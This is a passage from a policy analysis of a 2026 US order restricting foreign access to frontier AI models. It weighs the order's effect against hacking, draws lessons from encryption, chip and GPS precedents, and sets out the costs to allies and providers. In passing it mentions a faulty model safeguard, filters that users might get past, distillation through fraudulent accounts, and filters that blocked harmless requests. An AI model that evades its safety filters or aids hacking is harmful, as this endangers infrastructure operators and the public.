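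These figures suggest that officials should plan to end a restriction about four months after a model's release, the short end of AISI's range. They could extend it if tests of the newest open models found nothing comparable and defenders were still fixing serious weaknesses. They should also be ready to end it early, since a single company, Chinese or American, could close the gap at any time by publishing a model's weights. Amazon, whose warning led to the June order, published Ergo's weights on 1 December, and American reviewers have reportedly exempted open models.

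The gap could also lengthen. Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, and other developers may hold back weights for longer as their models grow more dangerous. Limits on distillation might lengthen the gap too if Chinese companies depend on copying American models to keep up, though how much they do is unclear. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which Martin cites, expects open models to match today's best closed ones in 2027.

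This calculation works for hacking because software can be patched, but it would not apply in the same way to a model that helped people make a pathogen. A delay in that case would be most useful if governments used the time to take other precautions, such as making DNA suppliers screen their orders. AISI also warns against applying its measurements to abilities other than hacking.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

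The United States has tried before to keep a digital capability from foreigners. Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled strong encryption as a munition, largely so that American intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. Companies could easily export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible keys. Each extra bit doubles the number, so the 128-bit browsers sold to Americans had 2<sup>88</sup> times as many keys for an attacker to try.

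The weak export version soon became too easy to break. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message from Netscape's export browser in eight days, mostly with ordinary workstations. Foreigners also had alternatives. PGP, an encryption program by the American programmer Phil Zimmermann, had been spreading abroad over the internet since 1991, and volunteers in Europe later scanned its source code from printed books, which the controls did not cover. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

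President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's more lenient list in 1996. In January 2000 the department allowed exports of encryption with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. The government relaxed the rules partly because of foreign competition, but also because online banks and shops needed strong encryption, American software companies complained of lost sales, and Daniel Bernstein's lawsuit had raised doubts about whether the licensing system was legal.

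The controls had some effect, because most people abroad used whatever encryption came with their browser. But a careful spy or criminal could install PGP, so the controls worked best on the people the government had least reason to fear. They also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

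A hosted AI model is easier to control than an encryption program because the user never receives a copy and because a rival is harder to build. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from published descriptions, but building a rival to Mythos 5 takes a large team and a great many chips, so substitutes for frontier models take months to appear.

AI also differs from encryption because its models keep improving. Once foreigners had 128-bit encryption, a better American product would have given them little more, so the controls had nothing left to protect. A government that loses its lead on one AI model may still have a lead on the next. The encryption precedent is therefore a good argument against permanently restricting one model, but a weaker argument against briefly restricting each new one.

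### What chip controls can and cannot show

Chip controls have a longer record than controls on services, though the rules have changed repeatedly. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. This is consistent with the controls having kept chips from Chinese companies, but doesn't prove it, because American companies also spend far more on data centres.

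Chinese companies have nevertheless produced most of the leading open models. Epoch AI has put their general lag at four months on average since January 2026. Critics of chip controls take this as evidence that the controls have failed. Supporters can reply that the lag would be shorter if Moonshot and Z.ai had all the chips they wanted. Either side could be right, since nobody knows how good Kimi K3 would have been without the controls.

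A shortage of chips matters much less to a hacker than to a company that wants to train a frontier model or serve millions of customers, because a hacker can rent enough computing power for a $42 attack or a $1,000 browser exploit almost anywhere. So even very effective chip controls would not keep a published model from criminals. But they could delay the next open model, which would make controls on services more useful by giving defenders more time to finish their repairs.

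The failures of chip controls are also a poor guide to how well controls on services will work. Access to a service is easier to cut off, because a provider can close a false account within minutes of discovering it, whereas a smuggled chip keeps working for its new owner. But access may also be easier to get, since a barred user of a hosted model may need only a borrowed login, while smuggling chips takes trucks, warehouses and forged papers.

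## What do the controls cost allied users and AI providers?

Even a control that delays attackers by only a few months has drawbacks, some of which fall on people in friendly countries. The best evidence so far is the Anthropic outage of June 2026. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of its financial cost, but there are reports of which users lost access to which models and for how long.

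### What users lost in June 2026

Legion LegalTech's loss is the best documented, because the company sued. According to HSF Kramer, Legion alleges that cutting off its Canadian teams significantly affected its business. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some companies had to stop work mid-task because they had built the models into their production systems. Few companies can have depended heavily on Fable 5, since it had been on sale for only three days. Older Claude models kept working, so most customers could go back to the ones they had used the week before. The same order would have done far more damage six months after launch.

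Allied governments had also only just begun to get access to Mythos. On 2 June, Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. They included the Japanese government and several Japanese banks, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese Govt, Banks among 150 Entities Newly Given Mythos Access*. Canada's cyber security agency gained access the same day, as BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* reports. Its EU counterpart, ENISA, was still negotiating, according to LeoDex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls*, so it lost only the prospect of access.

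Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that Japan was still setting up its test environment and that a suspension was "not necessarily a major issue" (Financial Services Agency, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance*, 16 June 2026). She was more concerned that the US government had given no official explanation, and that three days of public release might already have increased the risk of attacks.

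Some members of Project Glasswing could still use an older version, Mythos Preview, according to The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, which cites Bloomberg. OODA Loop's *Early Users of Anthropic Mythos Still Have Access After US Order* reports that these members included banks and technology firms. Canada's agency had received the Preview version, so it may have lost nothing.

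US restrictions also cut off some of the government's own defenders. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that some NSA analysts lost access to the model. An editor at The Economist, citing a US official, said those affected included the teams that attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses.

### The G7's request for access

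The G7 leaders met in France three days after the order. Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relays a New York Post report in which an unnamed American official called exempting another country "completely illogical". The sourcing is thin, but the first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American, which fits the report.

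Exempting Britain would have defeated the order's purpose if the aim was to keep American technology in American hands. But an exemption would not have been illogical if the aim was to stop people from exploiting a faulty safeguard, because British users were no more dangerous than the Americans who were allowed to keep their access.

French President Emmanuel Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI if it could be shut off at any moment, according to Stargardter's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. He called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction but thought it a "good thing" that officials recognised the danger of frontier models, Newsday (2026) reports. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney blamed nobody, but said the mistake would be to learn nothing and fail to "build out and diversify", according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk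 of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026).

These claims are predictions and bargaining positions, not reports of actual losses. Macron also has a domestic reason to stress American unreliability, since he has staked part of his legacy on making France an AI power (Euronews, 2026). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued more cooperatively that shared access was in both sides' interest because their financial systems are interconnected (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026).

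The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that could admit countries or companies, but by October the EU still had no guarantee of access. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, reports that Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital official, went to Washington to join Pax Silica, an American-led supply-chain alliance. His main request was guaranteed access to chips and models, but he did not get it. Reiners also says that controls on frontier models have only tightened since the summit, which is hard to reconcile with the end of the licence requirement on 30 June. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, more accurately describes Washington as swinging between restricting access and widening it.

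### Why supplier contracts gave no remedy

In a typical contract for a cloud or AI service, the provider promises a certain level of availability and gives the customer a credit if it falls short. The contract also excuses the provider when the law forbids it to supply the service, so a government-ordered outage is not usually a breach.

Woodward and Rogoyski explain that companies' continuity plans did not cover this risk because the companies had assumed that the provider could repair any failure. Buying Fable 5 from a second seller did not help either, since Amazon's customers also lost access to it.

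Even a full refund could fall well short of the loss. Suppose a firm pays $10,000 a month for a model that 20 developers use. A refund for 18 days would be about $6,000. If each developer costs $500 a day and gets a tenth less done over the 12 working days in those 18, the firm loses $12,000 worth of work, not counting the cost of any late deliveries.

A large customer might be able to negotiate for notice of a withdrawal, help moving to another model and the right to end the contract. But no contract with a provider can bind the Commerce Department. Fiona Phillips, a British lawyer quoted in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, contrasts the June order with semiconductor controls, which governments generally announce early enough for companies to account for them in their contracts.

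### When defenders lose a model

A security team that loses access to a model is at a disadvantage if attackers keep a comparable one. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that this could happen to an allied country that obeys an American order while attackers use open-weight models and fraudulent accounts. On 24 June, while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still offline, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) urged Canadian organisations to act on the risks of frontier AI. It was following up a warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

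The size of the disadvantage is uncertain. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an IBM study in which organisations that used AI and automation extensively for security saved over $2 million per breach on average. Those organisations may also have had better security staff and larger budgets, and the study was not about frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that sorting alerts, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first often don't require the best model.

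Losing access to a frontier model matters most to teams that look for unknown weaknesses. Eighteen days without one probably did little lasting harm, and no public report appears to link an attack to the outage. A year without one would do more harm. Defenders could now fall back on Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matches Mythos 5 at hacking, but they would be well behind anyone with access to a newer closed model such as GPT-6 Astra.

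### What providers lost

Anthropic does not appear to have published how much it lost in sales from the outage. The revenue it gave up by barring Chinese-owned companies in 2025 is a poor guide to that loss, because the bar was its own policy and had no end date. The June order came at an awkward time for Anthropic, which had confidentially filed to go public on 1 June, according to BetaKit. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI developers spend far ahead of their earnings and depend on investors' confidence, and that a growing share of their revenue comes from abroad.

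Compliance work falls on customers as well as developers. Greenberg Traurig advised both to consider whether they needed internal controls to establish the nationality of AI users. HSF Kramer adds that a multinational team might be allowed to use a model in the United States but not to share it with foreign colleagues. Each customer would then have to check its own staff, even if the developer already screened users well. Nobody seems to have added up these costs.

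Competitors quickly used the order in their marketing. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model without borders (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*). The Japanese developer Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say the timing was not a coincidence. However, nobody can train a large model in a day, so the order could have changed the advertising and perhaps the launch date, but not the competition itself.

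James Lewis, writing for the think tank CEPA, says that the order damaged American companies' brands in ways that will be hard to repair, and that European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers. He may be right, but he gives no sales figures.

### The 61 per cent figure

OpenRouter is a platform that passes customers' requests to many different models. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 per cent of its traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026.

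The June order cannot explain most of that rise. Graylin and Rosenwasser published the figure on 1 July, less than three weeks after the order, and the growth had begun about a year and a half earlier. They blame the older chip controls, which they think pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper models and give them away. Low prices and better quality would have attracted customers anyway, and the figure doesn't show how much of the rise was due to the controls.

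The percentages also have different bases, since the first is a share of all traffic and the second is a share of traffic to the top models only. If the top models carried 60 per cent of all traffic, for example, 61 per cent of that would be about 37 per cent of all traffic. Any traffic to less popular Chinese models would add to that figure.

OpenRouter measures tokens rather than revenue. If a token from a Chinese model cost a tenth as much as one from another model, a 61 per cent share of tokens would bring in only about 14 per cent of the revenue. OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because they have chosen a platform that makes it easy to switch models. The data exclude customers that contract directly with Anthropic or OpenAI, as a bank might.

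Comparing weekly shares just before and after 12 June would be better evidence of the order's effect, but still hard to interpret. GLM-5.2 came out on 13 June and would have gained some users even without the order.

### Shutting out foreign staff

Froman points out in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that the order shut out Anthropic employees, including some who created and maintain the models. Graylin and Rosenwasser say that foreign-born people make up as much as 70 per cent of technical staff at the leading laboratories, and that a ban on foreign nationals locks out most of their engineers. This overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are American citizens or permanent residents, whom the export rules do not treat as foreign persons. If half of them were, a company with a 70 per cent foreign-born staff would still have to shut out 35 per cent of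 its staff, which would be very disruptive.

In *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council sees a chance for European, Canadian and Asian companies to recruit these engineers. It admits that France has few frontier AI jobs outside a handful of companies such as Mistral. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an 89 per cent fall since 2017 in the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States. Almost all of the fall came before the June order, so the order did not cause the problem, though it could make it worse.

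### How allies hedge

An ally can reduce its dependence on American models in several ways, but none replaces guaranteed access to the best ones.

| Hedge | Indicative cost | What it protects against | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second American supplier | Extra subscriptions and testing | An outage or order affecting one company | An order covering several American companies |
| Open-weight model run at home | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for a national system | Loss of any foreign service | Imported chips, and future models that developers may not publish |
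| Sovereign cloud | Varies with the rules and the site | Foreign access to sensitive data | Withdrawal of an American model hosted there |
| Shared regional computing | €200 billion target for the EU's programme | Too little capacity to train or run models | Imported chips and a shortage of expertise |
| Negotiated guarantee | Political concessions | Sudden loss of the best models | A change of policy in Washington |

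Japan has tried to use several suppliers. In May, its Financial Services Agency published Katayama's announcement that OpenAI would give certain banks access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. During the June outage, the country's three largest banks became eligible for an advanced Google tool, according to Jiji Press' *3 Japan Megabanks Eligible to Use Google’s Advanced AI Tool* (2026). Having several suppliers protects the banks if one company has a dispute with the US government, but all three suppliers are American. Japan had also agreed its Mythos access with the US Treasury, as a 2 June transcript from the agency shows, but that agreement did not stop another US department from restricting the newer model.

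Open-weight models offer more independence if the user keeps a copy of the weights and has the chips to run them. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 chips for Kimi K3. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion. At the same cost per chip, 64 would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million, before staff and electricity. A national system would need many sets of this size to serve hospitals, power companies and ministries at once.

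The supply of open models also depends on politics. In July 2026, after reports that the United States was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, an association representing 179 founders and member companies asked for safeguards based on what a model can do and how it is used, not on whether its weights are published. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others argued in a statement that defenders need open models too. China could also stop its developers from publishing weights. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend storing the weights locally and regularly practising the switch from a hosted model to the local one.

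Sovereign-cloud rules offer limited protection against a cut-off. The French AI and Digital Council says that hosting data and computing in France would give negotiators some leverage but would not stop Washington from switching off an American service. A national data centre mostly replaces one American dependency with another, according to an index from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. About 70 per cent of the sovereign AI projects in the index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

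Even large regional computing projects are smaller than the leading companies' sites. The EU plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, whereas SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 already has about 550,000. Britain has committed £2 billion to expanding its public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. These machines can run good models, test them and adapt them to national needs, but they will not match the capacity of frontier training clusters.

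Guarantees require political concessions. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in exchange for its partnership. Larger allies may have more to offer. The EU, for example, is home to ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips. France reportedly lifted its objections to Pax Silica only after receiving informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American chip controls.

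The United States hedges too. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs its national-security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep operational control of important systems. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend much the same for allies.

### GPS and Galileo

Satellite navigation shows how allies may react to the risk of losing a service. Until 2000, the United States deliberately made the civilian signal of its Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate. Even after that, it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis, and European governments still agreed in 2002 to fund their own system, Galileo. Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost of these alternatives at tens of billions of dollars, and conclude that allies never fully believe assurances of access.

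Besides fearing denial, Europe wanted a space industry and a system under civilian control, and Russia and China would have had military reasons to build their own systems whatever the United States promised. But Galileo is a good precedent for the aftermath of June 2026, because Europe paid for it after the restriction had ended. Commerce similarly lifted its controls on Anthropic while reserving the right to reimpose them.

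The possibility of a cut-off can be enough to justify buying a hedge. A hedge is worth buying if its yearly cost is less than the chance of a cut-off that year multiplied by the damage the hedge would prevent. Suppose a cut-off would cost a country $2 billion, and a hedge costing $100 million a year would prevent half of that damage. The hedge is worth buying if the chance of a cut-off is above 10 per cent a year. A country that raised its estimate from 2 to 12 per cent after June would now buy the hedge, even if it never lost access again.

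Duplicating frontier AI would be harder than duplicating GPS, because a model can fall behind within months, while a navigation satellite can work for more than a decade. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the cost of a frontier training run has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a country that wanted to match the leaders in three years would have to spend about 14 times what the leaders spend per run today.

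Duplication has some benefits, however. Many phones now use GPS and Galileo together, which gives their owners better coverage and a backup. A strong European AI developer could also give customers more choice, even if Europe funded it out of distrust.

### Cheaper ways to restrict access

A government can reduce the harm to allies by changing who loses access, how quickly, or to what. Each change gives up some security.

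| Design | What allies keep | Security given up |
|---|---|---|
| Standing exception for allies | Access for their citizens and companies | Protection against adversaries who open accounts through allied countries |
| Notice period | Time to move to another model | Days in which attackers can still use or copy the model |
| Continuity guarantee | Access for named defenders, or to an older model for everyone | Some freedom to act in an emergency, and bargaining power |
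| Limit on one capability | Everything except, for example, advanced hacking | Certainty, because users may get past the filter |

A standing exception for allied companies would resemble the AI Diffusion Rule's treatment of companies from close partner countries. It suits a restriction meant to stop China or Russia from getting a model, as long as allied companies check their customers and owners, but not a restriction prompted by a faulty safeguard.

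During a notice period, the provider could refuse new accounts immediately and give customers it has already verified a week to switch. Capping each account's use that week would limit how much distillers could copy.

Woodward and Rogoyski suggest a continuity guarantee under which cyber security agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries keep their access when the public loses it. This would preserve much of a model's defensive value, but one careless or infiltrated organisation could leak access. A government could take less risk by guaranteeing everyone the previous generation of models. By the time Anthropic replaced Mythos 5 in November, an open-weight model had roughly matched it at hacking, so a promise never to withdraw Mythos 5 would by then have added little risk. Anthropic's older models stayed available in June, but customers had no guarantee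 that they would.

Anthropic already limits individual capabilities. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) describes how Fable 5 passed requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to an older model. At first Anthropic didn't tell users when it switched models over suspected distillation, but it apologised and made the switch visible after researchers complained. If Commerce had asked only for a stricter filter on hacking, a law firm in Toronto could have kept working. But Fable 5's filters had already blocked harmless requests and still had a gap.

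The government could combine the last two designs by blocking the dangerous capability for the public and keeping it available to named defenders in allied countries. It would still need a way to withdraw the whole model if the filter failed completely.

### The case for bearing the costs

Some critics of the June order accept that restrictions can be justified. Graylin and Rosenwasser grant that a model like Mythos could give a hostile actor real advantages against fragile financial systems and infrastructure if the model's safeguards failed. The Stimson Center says a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind, though it would prefer more effort to repair software. It notes that the administration proposed cutting $700 million from the federal agency that helps defend American infrastructure.

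Allies would benefit from effective restrictions because they would be among the victims of an attack. Katayama complained to Washington that the public release might have been dangerous, as well as that the models had disappeared. Von der Leyen cited interconnected financial systems as a reason to share models, but they are also a reason for caution, since a successful attack on American banks could spread to European ones.

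The costs can be small compared with the harm at stake. To take hypothetical figures, a restriction that cost allied users and providers $1 billion would be worth imposing if it reduced the chance of a $100 billion attack by more than one percentage point. Supporters therefore don't need to believe an attack is likely.

Reiners argues that Europe's fear of a deliberate "kill switch" is overblown, because the order was a hasty response to a security report and Washington has less self-destructive ways to pressure its allies. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown it works. Both can be right, since an ally loses access whether or not the United States meant to coerce it.

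If Anthropic's tests of weaker models are right, the June order probably did little to reduce the risk of an attack. The burden on allied users and AI providers would be much easier to justify for a model with a dangerous ability that no open-weight model could match, especially if allied defenders kept their access.
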